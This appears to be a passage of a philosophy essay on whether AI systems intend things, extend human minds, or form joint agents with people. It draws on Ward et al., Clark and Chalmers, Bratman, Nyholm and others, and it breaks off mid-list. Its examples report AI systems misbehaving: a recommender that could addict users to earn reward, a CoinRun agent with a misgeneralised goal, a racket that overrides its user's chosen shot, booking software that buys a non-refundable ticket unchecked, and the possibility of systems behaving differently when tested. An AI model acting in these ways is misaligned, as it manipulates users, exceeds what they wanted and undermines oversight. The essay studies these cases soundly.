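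Suppose fetching the right cup is worth 1, fetching the wrong cup is worth −1, and asking a question subtracts 0.1 because it is a nuisance. If the probability that the person wants the first cup is 0.88, fetching it straight away is worth 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76 on average. Asking first is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the machine should ask. It should fetch the cup without asking only when the probability is above 0.95. If a mistake is worth −9 instead of −1, as it might be with a non-refundable ticket, the threshold rises to 0.99. Booking software built this way would probably have shown the traveller the night flight before paying for it.

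Help can change a person's goal, but the standard version of the game assumes that she has had the same goal from the start and that her conduct gradually reveals it. As the arm drifts towards the first cup, she may think "oh, that one will do" and stop pushing. The software would count this as success, but she would also have stopped pushing if she had wanted the first cup all along, or if she still wanted the second and was tired of fighting the arm.

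*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where this matters more. A recommendation algorithm is rewarded when a user watches what it recommends. The user prefers either comedy or drama, but she will also watch anything addictive, so the algorithm can earn the full reward by showing her either what she prefers or something addictive. If it did the latter, software that treated watching as evidence of what she wanted would conclude that she had wanted the addictive show. Her underlying preference doesn't change in this example, so we can say that the algorithm ignored it. If the show also changed her tastes, she would have an earlier preference and a later one, and it is not obvious which the algorithm should satisfy.

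When a person's goal changes, a machine that serves her earlier goal will resist genuine changes of mind, which Bratman's account allows when people find a good reason to reconsider. A machine that serves her later goal can do well by getting her to want whatever is easiest to supply. Counting only the changes that would have happened without the machine would rule out good suggestions along with manipulation. I think it is better to look at why the machine acted, and in particular whether it did so in order to change her mind.

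### Intention as the reason for a choice

Ward and colleagues say, roughly, that an agent intends an outcome if it chose its action for the sake of that outcome. They test this by supposing that some other action was guaranteed to produce the same outcome. If the other action would then be just as good for the agent, the agent intended the outcome. Alice waters her plants, but she wouldn't bother if they were going to grow anyway, so she intends them to grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would have no reason to start the fire if the insurance money were coming anyway, but he would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

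Ward and colleagues also call the loss of the car unintentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's judgment about the man at the pump suggests that the loss was intentional, since Bob, like that man, foresaw the harm and carried on.

In the formal version, a *policy* π is a rule for choosing actions, and U is how well things go by the agent's own goals. The agent intends an outcome of π if there is an alternative policy π′ such that

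E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with the outcome fixed as π would have produced it]

where E stands for the expected value. Suppose the booking software cares only about price, and had to choose between the night flight at €180 and a direct flight at €260. Its utility is −180 for the first and −260 for the second. If we fix the price at €180 whichever flight it books, the direct flight is also worth −180, so the condition holds and the software intended the low price. If we fix the stopover instead, the direct flight is still worth −260. The condition fails, so the software did not intend the stopover. By this definition, nobody did.

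Ward and colleagues add two refinements for harder cases. Someone may give to charity partly to help, partly to impress her friends and partly for the tax deduction, when no single benefit would have been enough. The first refinement therefore allows several outcomes to be fixed together, but only the smallest set that is enough, which excludes side effects such as receiving the charity's newsletter. The second excludes outcomes that the agent's choice did not affect. If a user falls asleep with the app running, the recommendation algorithm still gets its reward, but it did not intend her to "watch" in her sleep.

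Necessary means count as intended too. A robot that has to get beans to make coffee intends to get the beans. Likewise, the algorithm intends to addict the user if that is how it gets her to watch, but not if she would have watched anyway and the addiction is a by-product.

All this depends on the agent's beliefs and goals, which are hard to determine in a trained system. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, which fixes the outcome and checks whether the system changes what it does. Since a single booking could not show what the traveller's software was aiming for, one could offer it a direct flight at the night flight's price and see which it buys. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree for a system that always responds optimally to such changes and switches policy whenever another is just as good.

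They apply the behavioural test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put it directly in front of the trained system, the system ignored it and ran on to the end, so collecting the coin was apparently not what it intended. A system trained with coins in many different places did change course. (How a learned goal comes to differ from the designer's is a separate question.)

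Tests on GPT-4, a language model from 2023, gave less clear results. When a user wrote that he might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, it told him to call for help. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. This suggests that it had intended to get him medical attention. But GPT-4 also translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, this result implies that it had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that naming it made the model give more weight to avoiding harm. The added sentence was supposed to fix one outcome without changing anything else, which is difficult to do with a language model.

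The behavioural version also attributes intention to very simple systems. If you warm a room with a fire, the thermostat switches the boiler off, so by this definition it seems to intend a warm room. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say that it is more appropriate for systems that can be better modelled as rational agents. Their position is close to Dennett's intentional stance. A follower of Searle could accept all of their results without agreeing that any of these systems intends anything.

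### The intention quotient

Ward and colleagues' test gives a yes or a no. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, uses a number, the *intention quotient*, to show how strongly an agent's behaviour favours an outcome:

intention quotient = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

P_agent is the probability of the outcome under the agent's actual policy. P_min and P_max are the lowest and highest probabilities that any policy in a chosen set could achieve. A quotient of 1 means the agent did as much as possible to bring the outcome about, and 0 means it did as much as possible to avoid it. The gap P_max − P_min measures how much the agent could affect the outcome. Cano Córdoba calls this gap "agency", though it doesn't measure whether the agent acts for reasons. When the gap is small, the quotient is weak evidence of intention.

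He tried the measure on a simulated accident in which a car hits a pedestrian near a crossing. A parked truck blocked the view and a puddle made the road slippery. The driver's quotient was 0.73, but the gap was only 0.18, because the driver could have done little to change the outcome. He then varied the puddle, the truck and the pedestrian's caution. Over 21 scenarios the gap rose to 0.52 and the quotient to 0.86. Both passed his thresholds for evidence of intention, 0.5 for the gap and 0.75 for the quotient, which he calls reasonable but arbitrary. A cautious driver scored 0.14. A reckless one, who ignored the pedestrian, scored 0.53, and 100 scenarios were not enough for a verdict.

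These results match how he designed the three drivers, one of which he programmed to hit the pedestrian if it got the chance. That is encouraging, but the test is easy, and he says proper validation would need a comparison with human judgements. The quotient also ignores what the agent believes. In his example, a car that misreads 30 on speed signs as 80 would show evidence of intending to speed in slow zones, although it is trying to keep to the limit.

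The quotient seems a natural measure of whether a machine augments a person's intention. Suppose the outcome is lifting the first cup within a minute, and the available policies give it a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. The woman with the joystick has a 0.5 probability of success by herself, so her quotient is (0.5 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.5. With the machine's help the probability is 0.8, and the pair's quotient is 0.7 / 0.8, or about 0.88. By Cano Córdoba's thresholds, the evidence goes from inconclusive to good.

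But it is unclear whose intention this is good evidence of, because two different explanations would produce the same numbers. She may have scored 0.5 alone because she wanted the first cup but found the joystick difficult, in which case the machine helped her do what she intended. Or she may have scored 0.5 because she didn't care which cup she got, and the machine steered her to the first because it had learned to favour it.

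The score also depends on the choice of policies. If her hands are so unsteady that 0.5 is the best she could do alone, she scores a perfect 1 when measured against her own range of 0.1 to 0.5. Adding the machine would then seem to lower the score to 0.88, although she is now much more likely to get her cup. Scores for a person and a pair are comparable only if they use the same range, but with a shared range, a lack of skill lowers the score just as a lack of intention would.

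One can learn a little more by keeping the machine's policy fixed and varying only what she does. If nothing she did could take the probability below 0.75 or above 0.85, her influence is 0.1, and the machine was mostly in charge. This separates their contributions, but it doesn't show what she wanted or whether the two intended anything together. Cano Córdoba's framework treats everyone except one agent as part of the environment, and he explicitly leaves shared intentions aside.

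### Scoring intention-like behaviour

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, want to measure how far a system behaves like something with intentions, whatever it is trying to do. They call this "functional intentionality". Despite the name, it concerns behaviour that resembles intending, not aboutness, and they say that it implies neither consciousness nor legal personhood. Their test scores a system from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions:

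- purpose, or behaviour organised around a stable objective;
- foresight, or anticipation of consequences;
- volition, or starting things without being told to;
- temporal commitment, or sticking with a plan over time and through interruptions;
- coherence, or consistency between means and ends.

The average determines a level from 0 to 4. Level 3 starts at 3.0 and level 4 at 3.6. Chiappetta and Mahari argue that developers control much of this through choices about memory, planning and access to tools. They want human oversight to increase with the level, and suggest that developers keep systems at level 1 or 2 where the context calls for it.

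The test is a proposal, not a validated benchmark, and has not yet been used to measure any real system. Its only score, about 3.0, is an estimate for an imaginary program that drafts contracts. It is not yet known whether different raters would agree, or whether systems might behave differently when someone is testing them.

Averaging also hides differences that matter for oversight. A system that scores 3 on every dimension reaches level 3, but so does one that scores 4 on purpose, foresight and commitment, 3 on coherence and 0 on volition, which means it never starts anything on its own. Chiappetta and Mahari recommend looking at the separate dimensions when choosing safeguards. This helps with the averaging problem but not with the traveller's question, because software that pursued an airline's commission as steadily and cleverly as it might have pursued her comfort would get the same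 score on each dimension.

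## Whether a machine can be part of a person's own mind

If the booking software were part of the traveller's mind, she would have chosen the stopover roughly as people choose their usual route home, without thinking about it. A well-known argument reaches a similar conclusion, extravagant as it sounds, about a paper notebook.

### Otto's notebook

In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that some of a person's thinking takes place outside her head. One of their examples is the video game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit the gaps below. A player can imagine the shape turning or press a button that turns it on the screen. They cite measurements showing that imagining a quarter turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while finding the button and turning the shape takes about 300. Players often press the button just to find out whether a shape will fit.

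Suppose a player had a brain implant that turned shapes as fast as the button does. Clark and Chalmers expect us to count the implant's work as part of her thinking. The button does the same work, and the only obvious difference is that it is outside her skull. They conclude that this is not a good enough reason to treat the two cases differently. According to their *parity principle*, something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it does a job that we would readily call thinking inside the head.

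Brie Gertler separates this claim about processes from a more contentious one about particular beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes useful facts in a notebook that he takes everywhere. He looks up the address and walks to the same place. The argument then runs:

1. What makes a state a belief is the part it plays in guiding and explaining what a person does.
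2. The entry in Otto's notebook plays the same part for him as Inga's stored memory plays for her.
3. It makes no difference that the entry is outside his body.
4. So Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, and the notebook is part of what made this true.

One objection to the second premise is that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers answer that this adds a pointless step. Nobody explains Inga's walk by saying she believes the address is in her memory, and Otto uses his notebook just as routinely. They also imagine a twin of Otto, identical to him inside the skin, who once wrote "51st Street" by mistake. The twin walks to the wrong street, and the simplest explanation is that he believes something different from Otto.

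A notebook doesn't become part of someone's mind merely by being useful. Clark and Chalmers name four features of Otto's case:

- he rarely acts on a matter covered by the notebook without consulting it;
- he can get at the information easily;
- he accepts what he reads automatically;
- he accepted it at some time in the past, and it is there because he did.

In "The Extended Mind", Clark and Chalmers proposed conditions under which information stored outside the head could count as a person's belief. The last condition was that the person had consciously endorsed the information in the past. They doubted whether belief requires this, since people may pick up some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them. Philosophers often call conditions of this kind the "trust and glue" criteria.

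Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that the argument confuses an influence on thinking with a part of it. They joke that, by this reasoning, a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Clark replies that a part of a thinking system need not think by itself, just as a single nerve cell doesn't.

Another objection relies on the difference between original and derived intentionality. The ink in Otto's notebook is about the museum only because people read it in a certain way, but on Searle's view Inga's memory needs no reader. Anyone who agrees with Searle therefore has a reason to reject the third premise. Dennett's followers have much less reason to reject it, because we can predict where Otto will walk by treating him as a believer.

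Vincent Müller regards the whole dispute as verbal, about where to draw the boundary of the word "mental". But the boundary also affects who or what we say was mistaken. If the notebook entry is part of the twin's mind, he was wrong about the address, but if it is only a source he consulted, the error was in the notebook.

### From beliefs to intentions

Suppose Otto's notebook also contains the entry "Thursday: museum". To be part of an intention in Bratman's sense, the entry has to give Otto problems to solve, rule out options and keep him trying. It can do all three if he reads it on Wednesday evening and works out which bus to take, checks Thursday's page before answering a lunch invitation and so declines, and writes in another day if the museum is closed. Many people with good memories use a diary in much the same way.

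Automatic endorsement needs some adjustment for intentions, however, because endorsing a stored intention means still being committed to it, whereas endorsing a stored belief means taking it as true. Otto can read "Thursday: museum", remember nothing about it, trust that he meant it when he wrote it, and still decide to stay at home.

Unlike Otto's notebook, which does not act without him, the fare-watching software can buy a ticket after the traveller has given up the trip. The parity principle counts against treating such a purchase as carrying out her intention. If everything had happened inside her head, and her fingers had bought the ticket in March out of old habit after she had given up on Lisbon, we would call it a slip, like driving to the office on a Saturday. If she still wanted to go, the software would work more like a useful habit.

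So the argument does apply to intentions, but mainly to records that a person returns to and acts on. It gives less support to counting the stopover as hers, because she never accepted it in the past and it wasn't recorded anywhere for her to return to.

### The smart racket

Unlike a notebook, which contains what its owner wrote, a learning machine can add things the user never put there. Pérez-Verdugo's example is a smart tennis racket that anticipates a player's movements and adjusts them to improve her play. The player doesn't notice the adjustments, and playing with the racket can feel completely fluent.

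Philosophers have often taken this feeling as a sign that a tool has become part of its user. A blind man used to his cane feels the pavement at its tip, not the handle in his palm. Philosophers call such a tool *transparent*. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo explain that transparency was reasonable evidence as long as all the purposeful contributions came from the user, because a tool she stopped noticing was probably responding directly to what she was trying to do. But she can also stop noticing the racket while it pursues an aim she didn't set.

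Suppose the player tries a drop shot, which should fall just over the net. The racket was rewarded in training for winning points, and drop shots often lose them, so it tilts slightly and sends the ball deep into the far corner. She wins the point, and may even come to think she meant to play that shot. If she always plays with this racket and never questions what it does, it has the first three of Otto's features about as clearly as his notebook does. It lacks only the fourth, because she never accepted that change to her shot.

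A defender of the extended mind can point out that the player's own nervous system also corrects her strokes without her noticing. Pacherie's motor intentions work largely outside awareness, but they are still the player's. This seems right, so the racket can't be excluded from her mind just because she is unaware of what it does. The important difference is that her nervous system adjusts the swing to put the ball where she wants it, while the racket adjusts it to win the point.

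If she only wants to win the point and doesn't care how, these aims are the same, and the parity principle favours counting the racket as part of her skill. If she wants to play a drop shot, the aims differ. The racket feels the same to her in both cases, so she can't tell by feel whether it is extending her intention or replacing it.

### Degrees of integration

Some philosophers now treat this as a question of degree rather than a simple yes or no. According to Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, a second wave of work on the extended mind dropped the requirement that an outside resource must do what a brain does. Notes and diagrams can be valuable because they do things that brains do badly. In 2015, Richard Heersmink set out several dimensions on which a tool can be more or less integrated with its user. They include how much information passes between the two, how reliable and lasting the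 connection is, how much the user trusts the tool, how little she notices it, how easily she understands the information it provides, how closely it is tailored to her, and how much using it changes her.

The racket scores well on fit and on going unnoticed, but badly on being understood. The booking agent exchanges little information with the traveller, only a request and a ticket, though it could come to fit her better by learning from her earlier trips. Comparing the tools on these dimensions is more informative than asking whether each one is part of its user's mind. But none of the dimensions measures whether the tool's aims match the user's. A racket that fitted the player perfectly could still spoil her drop shots, and might do so more effectively because it would detect them sooner.

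Language models also raise a problem of trust. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that Otto doesn't check the facts in his notebook. Language models can give wrong answers confidently, so a sensible user checks what they produce. A model used this way fails the condition of automatic endorsement, and Margondai and colleagues conclude that people consult it rather than extend their minds with it. They also describe uncritical acceptance as the main way human-AI teams go wrong. By the original conditions, a user who accepts a model's answers without checking them would come closer to having an extended mind than one who checks.

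That odd result suggests that the condition is too strict. People sometimes check their own memories as well. Inga might ask a passer-by whether the museum is on 53rd or 54th Street, and her memory would still be part of her mind.

Margondai and colleagues prefer the idea of *AI extenders*, which they take from a 2019 paper by José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold. An extender adds to what a person can do without requiring her to accept its output automatically. Unlike a notebook or calculator, it also adapts and has considerable abilities of its own. These traits create the risk that she will lose the skill it extends, come to depend on it, or be manipulated through it.

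The proposal fits careful users better, but it drops one of the conditions that limited what counts as part of the extended mind. Critics have long worried that the original argument would make much of the internet part of everyone's mind. If a person can check something and still count it as an extension of her thinking, it is harder to explain why a good encyclopedia isn't one too. Margondai and colleagues are less interested in this classification than in what the person and machine achieve together, and in what happens to the person's abilities when she has to work without the machine.

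Margondai and colleagues report that Clark, Paul Smart and Robert Clowes argued in 2025 that *retrieval-augmented* language models and the extended mind have a similar structure. These systems search a store of documents and add relevant passages to the model's input before it answers. The model then relies on its store somewhat as Otto relies on his notebook.

If the store contains the user's own notes, it can also partly meet the fourth condition. If the traveller once wrote "never again" after a night flight to Athens, software that finds this note and rules out night flights is using a judgement that she made and recorded herself. But the software still has to interpret the note, and it might conclude instead that she dislikes Athens.

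### Noller's account of extended agency

The racket's aim came from its training, which people designed. In *Extended human agency*, Noller (2024) builds his account on this human origin. He understands intelligence as the capacity to realise purposes, and distinguishes setting a purpose for oneself from receiving it from elsewhere. AI always receives its purposes from elsewhere. They enter through its data, much of which people produced for their own reasons, through the algorithms people designed to solve problems, and through how people use the result. He therefore considers AI an extension of human action.

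He contrasts this with four other accounts:

- *Simulation:* AI imitates human intelligence. Noller thinks that the difference between imitating intelligence and having it matters less once we stop treating the machine as a separate subject.
- *Instrumentalism:* AI is just a tool. He thinks this underestimates how closely people are involved in it, for example when they supply its data by writing things online.
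- *Anthropomorphism:* AI is like a human being. This credits the machine with purposes that it only receives.
- *Indifference:* technological progress will merge AI with human intelligence, as Ray Kurzweil predicts. Noller's account needs the two to remain different, because only people start the process by setting purposes.

His account explains why the traveller's software is neither a hammer nor a travel agent. But a human purpose is not necessarily the traveller's own. The company that built the software had purposes, and so did the people who wrote the texts it learned from. A learned goal may not match anyone's purpose. People set the purpose of the CoinRun training, but none of them wanted a system that ignored the coin.

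*4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction* (Noller, 2025) extends the account to language models and discusses some of these worries. (The four Es describe thinking as embodied, embedded in an environment, enacted through activity, and extended into tools.) Noller accepts that AI can introduce new directions of its own by filtering, ranking and generating material. He also discusses several critics who think the field has been too optimistic. Aagaard complains of a "dogma of harmony" that leads researchers to overlook cases in which devices draw people into acting against their better judgement. Slaby writes of "mind invasion", in which technology shapes people's feelings and habits to suit an institution. Haraldsen observes that older memory techniques served their users' goals, whereas many digital products serve a company whose interests may conflict with the user's.

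The smart glasses that whispered the name of a sponsored wine fit Haraldsen's description well. They extended the winemaker's agency more than the wearer's.

### Three forms of cyborg intentionality

Noller builds on Don Ihde's work on how technologies shape people's experience of the world. The Dutch philosopher Verbeek also builds on Ihde in *Cyborg intentionality* (2008), which distinguishes three ways in which human and technological contributions can combine. Verbeek writes about intentionality, which is different from intention but connected to it. In *Composite Intentionality and Responsibility for an Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Redaelli (2022) explains that for Verbeek, a person must first be directed at the world and interpret it before they can form an intention to act.

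*Mediated* intentionality goes through a device, as when someone looks at the moon through a telescope. She does the looking, but the telescope affects what she can see. *Hybrid* intentionality arises when the technology merges with the person. Verbeek's examples include pacemakers, neural implants and antidepressants, where he thinks the human part can no longer be separated from the technological part. An online FutureLearn course writes this relation as (I / Technology) → World, to show that the person and the technology relate to the world as a single unit.

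In *composite* intentionality, a device has a directedness of its own, which adds to the person's. Redaelli's example is ultrasound in pregnancy. The scanner detects echoes that no human could hear and turns them into a picture, which the parents interpret. It also makes the fetus a possible patient, and the parents may have to make a decision that earlier parents never faced. Redaelli thinks that AI shows this form most clearly, because its contribution goes beyond what its designers or users intended. A follower of Searle could accept that a scanner directs people's attention and still hold that its picture has only derived intentionality.

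The boundaries between the forms are not always clear. The FutureLearn course classes the cochlear implant, which lets deaf people hear, as fusion. But *Embodying a translation technology*, a detailed study of the implant, argues that the wearer's relation to the world is not easy to classify.

In *Postphenomenology and Human Constitutive Technicity*, Pavanini (2024) makes three objections to Verbeek's idea of hybrid intentionality. First, it conflicts with Verbeek's own method, which needs to keep people and technologies distinct in order to study how they relate. Second, it exaggerates what is new, since a herbal infusion can alter body and mind as an antidepressant does, and dentures and tattoos became part of people's bodies long before neural implants did. The third and most serious objection is that it contradicts the rest of Verbeek's theory. He generally holds that technology helps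 to constitute how people relate to the world, but his account of the cyborg presupposes that intentionality was purely human until recent devices interfered with it.

Pavanini prefers the view, drawn from Peter Sloterdijk and Bernard Stiegler, that humans have been partly technological from the outset. For example, once stone chipping became widespread, individuals who were good at it were more likely to pass on their genes, so tools helped shape the species that made them.

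His objection applies more to the history in Verbeek's account than to the three categories. We can ask what an implant changed even if earlier technologies, such as writing and perhaps glasses, had already shaped its owner. To ask whether a machine extended her intention, we only need some idea of what she intended apart from that machine. This is usually possible with a racket or a booking agent, but less so with a device that reads her brain.

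### When the machine reads the brain

A brain-computer interface records brain activity and uses it to control a device such as a wheelchair or a robotic arm. The recordings are noisy and come from a small part of the brain, so designers increasingly use a learning machine as the *decoder*, the component that turns the recordings into commands.

Such a device can naturally be seen as a bridge. A paralysed man intends to lift a cup, an injury blocks the path from his brain to his arm, and the interface provides another path. The philosopher Walter Glannon defends a view of this kind, on which the device supplements the user's mental states and shares control with him without taking over. The decoder then performs part of the function of a motor intention. The parity principle therefore gives more reason to count the decoder as part of the man than to count Otto's notebook as part of Otto.

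However, during a long period of training, the decoder adapts to the man's signals while he learns to produce signals that it can use, and his brain reorganises itself as he learns. By the time the arm moves smoothly, the brain activity with which he starts a movement is partly a product of the decoder. One can't compare the movement with a command that existed independently of the device, because he would never have learned to produce the signal without it.

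Essmann and Mueller, whose work Noller cites, call this *hybrid agency*, meaning that agency is distributed between a person and technology that connects directly to the brain. They draw on the sociologist Werner Rammert, who separates three aspects of action: setting the goal, controlling the course, and producing the physical effect. People often hand over the physical effect first, but the other two can follow. A car supplies the movement, a navigation system chooses and changes the route, and a search engine even determines which results count as relevant. With a brain interface, the robotic arm supplies the force and the decoder helps to control the movement. More advanced software might also influence the goal.

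This is a useful way to describe how much a person has handed over. It is less clear that agency itself is distributed. In Rammert's approach, surgeons, engineers and funding agencies all contribute to the movement of the arm, but nobody would say that a funding agency lifted the cup. On the standard view of action, if the man meant to lift the cup and the arm lifted it, then he lifted it, however many others made that possible.

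Essmann and Mueller suggest judging a user's autonomy by whether he experiences his behaviour as voluntary and endorses it as his own. This matters to the user, but the tennis player could also say that her spoiled drop shot felt voluntary and that she endorses it as her own.

The difficulty increases when a language model interprets what the decoder finds. Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov (2026), in *Large Language Models as a Semantic Interface and Ethical Mediator*, describe what they call "agency erosion in translation". Their paper is conceptual and reports no trial, but it sets out three stages at which a person's meaning can change:

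1. The decoder reduces a complicated state of mind to a simple signal, such as yes or no, or a negative feeling.
2. The language model guesses what the signal means, using the situation, the person's history and patterns from its training.
3. The model turns the guess into a fluent sentence or a command.

Suppose the decoder detects that a woman who cannot speak is frustrated. The model might infer that she needs help, wants to do something else, or is in pain. If it has her old emails, it might then generate "Could someone please turn me over?" in a style much like hers. Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov point out that a faithful but clumsy message can be better than a polished one that distorts what she meant. The polished message is also harder for other people to doubt because it sounds like her.

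The speaker heard his colleague's suggestion of "abstruse" before he accepted it, but the decoder's sentence may reach the woman who cannot speak at the same moment as it reaches everyone else in the room. If the sentence is wrong, she has to object through the same decoder that contributed to the mistake, whereas the woman with the joystick could push back against a wrong movement, which gave evidence that did not depend on the software's guess.

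The obvious remedy is to show her the sentence first and let her approve it. If the decoder reads her yes or no correctly nine times out of ten, there is a one in ten chance that the system will say a sentence she has rejected. Asking three times and taking the majority answer reduces this to about one in 36, provided the errors are independent. But she can still choose only among the sentences the model offers, and the decoder reports the same yes whether a sentence is exactly what she wanted to say or just close enough to accept.

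## Whether a person and a machine can form one agent

Even if the booking software is not part of the traveller's mind, it might be her partner. Two friends planning a trip to Lisbon have separate minds, but they plan the trip together. Someone who says that a person and a machine "form a team" may mean only that they work together in this way, or may mean that the pair is itself an agent, as a company or a court arguably is, with goals and judgements that may differ from those of either member.

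Two strangers can carry a sofa upstairs together without forming a third agent. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, makes the same point about larger groups. Striking workers, or villagers cooperating for the good of their village, may share intentions, but the agents are still the individual people. So showing that people and machines act together would not settle whether they form a *group agent*, meaning an organised collective that acts on goals and judgements of its own.

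### Shared intention

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* asks what remains when we subtract what each person did from what they did together. It discusses an example of Searle's in which people scattered about a park all run to the same shelter when it starts to rain, each for his own sake. Dancers performing a piece that ended at the shelter might run in exactly the same way, but they would be doing it together.

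Most philosophers think the dancers have a *shared intention*, an intention of two or more agents to do something together. Bratman builds this out of ordinary intentions. On his account, Anna and Ben share an intention to paint a house if:

1. Anna intends that they paint the house, and Ben intends that they paint it.
2. Each intends that they do so because of both these intentions, and by way of plans that mesh.
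3. All this is common knowledge, so that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

Plans mesh if it is possible to carry them all out. If Anna plans to paint the whole house red and Ben plans to paint it all blue, they have to settle the colour first. If Ben has no plans about the colour, they don't need to settle it.

Searle would say that the booking software can't meet these conditions, because it has no intentions at all. But functionalists, who identify mental states by what they do, would count any state that plays the role of an intention as an intention. The software might have such a state, which keeps it searching when a flight sells out and makes it ignore flights to Porto.

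However, the first condition requires more than an intention to buy a ticket. The software would have to intend that *they* arrange the trip, her part included. One sign of this would be that it helps when her part goes wrong, for example by pointing out that she has mistyped her passport number. An ordinary web form can do that too, so a single helpful response proves little. Software that helped her with many kinds of problems its designers had not foreseen would be a better candidate.

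Bratman requires each participant to intend that their plans mesh. If a traveller has a meeting on the morning she lands, a night flight doesn't fit her plans. Software that happens to pick a daytime flight has a plan that meshes with hers, but to intend the meshing, it would have to change its choice if the meeting moved. A coding agent that drafts a specification, lets the developer change it, and then works from the changed version comes closer to meeting this requirement than software that takes one request and pays for a flight.

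Common knowledge could fail because of what the traveller believes. If she thinks of the software as an elaborate search form, she doesn't believe it intends anything, so the third condition fails whether or not the software has intentions.

Searle and Margaret Gilbert set stricter conditions. Searle thinks that each participant needs a *we-intention*, of the form "we intend to go for a walk". He holds that we-intentions cannot be reduced to individual intentions and that they depend on a basic biological capacity, which excludes present machines. He also allows that someone can have a we-intention and be mistaken about having a partner. The traveller could sincerely think "we are booking a trip" while the software intended nothing.

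Gilbert starts from what people owe each other. If two people are walking together and one leaves without a word, the other is entitled to complain. On Gilbert's account, they have a *joint commitment*, which obliges each to do their part and neither can cancel alone. Gilbert (2009), in *Shared intention and personal intentions*, also argues that a shared intention doesn't require matching personal ones. If two hikers agree to climb to the top of a hill and each privately decides to stop halfway, they still share the intention to reach the top until one of them speaks up.

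On this account, a machine could share an intention without having a personal one, but it would have to be capable of owing the traveller something and of holding her to her side of the arrangement. If she books a flight elsewhere while the software is still searching, she has wasted some computing time, but it is hard to see how she has let the software down.

### Supervised cars and raked leaves

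Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, sets a lower bar and argues that automated cars and military robots already clear it. He distinguishes grades of agency:

- *Basic agency* is pursuing goals in the light of some representation of the surroundings. A robot has it if it roams a room looking for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket.
- *Principled agency* is doing this within rules, as a footballer does.
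- *Supervised and deferential agency* is doing it under an authority who can stop the agent or take over.
- *Responsible agency* includes understanding criticism and either defending what one did or changing it.

Nyholm attributes the first three kinds of agency to an automated car, but only in traffic. The car uses its sensors and internal model to reach a destination, it follows traffic rules, and a passenger or the manufacturer's engineers can intervene. It lacks the fourth kind because it can't discuss the reasons for what it did.

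Nyholm argues that a self-driving car collaborates with the person it drives to the shops, because it serves that person's goal under that person's authority. He says the same of a military robot pursuing the goals of its commanding officers. He compares these machines to a child whose parent tells her to rake the leaves and keeps an eye on how she does it. He regards the raking as something they do together, even if the child does nearly all the work. Supervision alone isn't enough for collaboration, since a child who plays with her toys while her parents watch is still playing by herself. Nyholm wants to show that people usually remain responsible for what these machines do, much as an adult would be responsible if he got a child to help him rob a bank.

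One critic accepts that the car is a supervised agent but denies that it acts together with anyone. Searle's and Gilbert's accounts of acting together exclude the car, so Nyholm's best option is Bratman's. Suppose the passenger intends to use the car to get home, and the car, if we allow it intentions, intends to drive to her address. Bratman's first condition fails because neither intends that *they* drive home, even though the passenger can take over whenever she likes and the car does everything anyone wants it to do. So an agent can be supervised, and serve someone else's goal, without sharing an intention.

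A defender of Nyholm could answer that Bratman's conditions are the wrong test for a relationship between a supervisor and a subordinate. *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (Bratman, 2008) covers only small groups in which nobody has authority over the others. These include two people singing a duet and friends walking together, but not an orchestra with a conductor or a school trip led by a teacher. The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro has shown how to extend the account to groups with someone in charge. The person in charge intends the subordinate to adopt her orders as part of his plans, the subordinate intends to adopt them, and both know this. But Shapiro still requires them to share an intention or at least to accept a common plan, and the car can do its job without either.

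The critic proposes seeing the machine as an instrument that is also an agent. People have long used animals this way. Riders use horses to travel, and police use dogs to find drugs. These animals have their own goals and their handlers supervise them, but norms already exist for how breeders should train them and how careful their users should be. On this view, the same kind of norms can apply to a car.

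The argument about the passenger seems right, but it doesn't by itself show that the car is an instrument. A taxi passenger may also intend only to use the taxi to get home, while the driver intends only to take her to the address and earn the fare. They don't share an intention in Bratman's sense either, but the driver isn't her instrument in the way a horse is, because he can object to an instruction, ask for a reason, and answer for how he drives. So the case for calling the car an instrument depends on its lack of responsible agency, which Nyholm accepts.

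The two sides disagree less than the words "partner" and "instrument" suggest. They largely agree about what the car can do and that people answer for it. They disagree about whether serving another's goal under supervision is enough for acting together, and some human cases count against Nyholm's view. A prisoner who digs a ditch under guard serves someone else's goal under someone else's authority, but we would hesitate to say that he and the guard are digging the ditch together.

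The Lisbon booking fits Nyholm's account less well than the car does. The traveller set the goal, but she wasn't watching, and the software bought a non-refundable ticket before she could stop it. Nyholm notes that a car can collaborate with both its owner, who sets the destination, and its manufacturer, which determines how it gets there. If the company behind the booking software monitors and updates it, the company does most of the supervising, and the software collaborates with the traveller mainly in the sense that it carries out her request.

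### Group agents and artificial ones

List and Philip Pettit require a group agent to have the same three things that List requires of any agent: a representation of the world, goals, and the ability to act on both. A company might represent the world in its official forecasts, set its goals in a business plan, and act through its staff. People who happen to be walking down the same street at noon are not a group agent, because they have beliefs and goals only as individuals.

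It may sound as if "the company wants higher profits" is just shorthand for what its managers want. List argues that it can be literally true:

1. We cannot make sense of what some organised groups do without treating them as agents.
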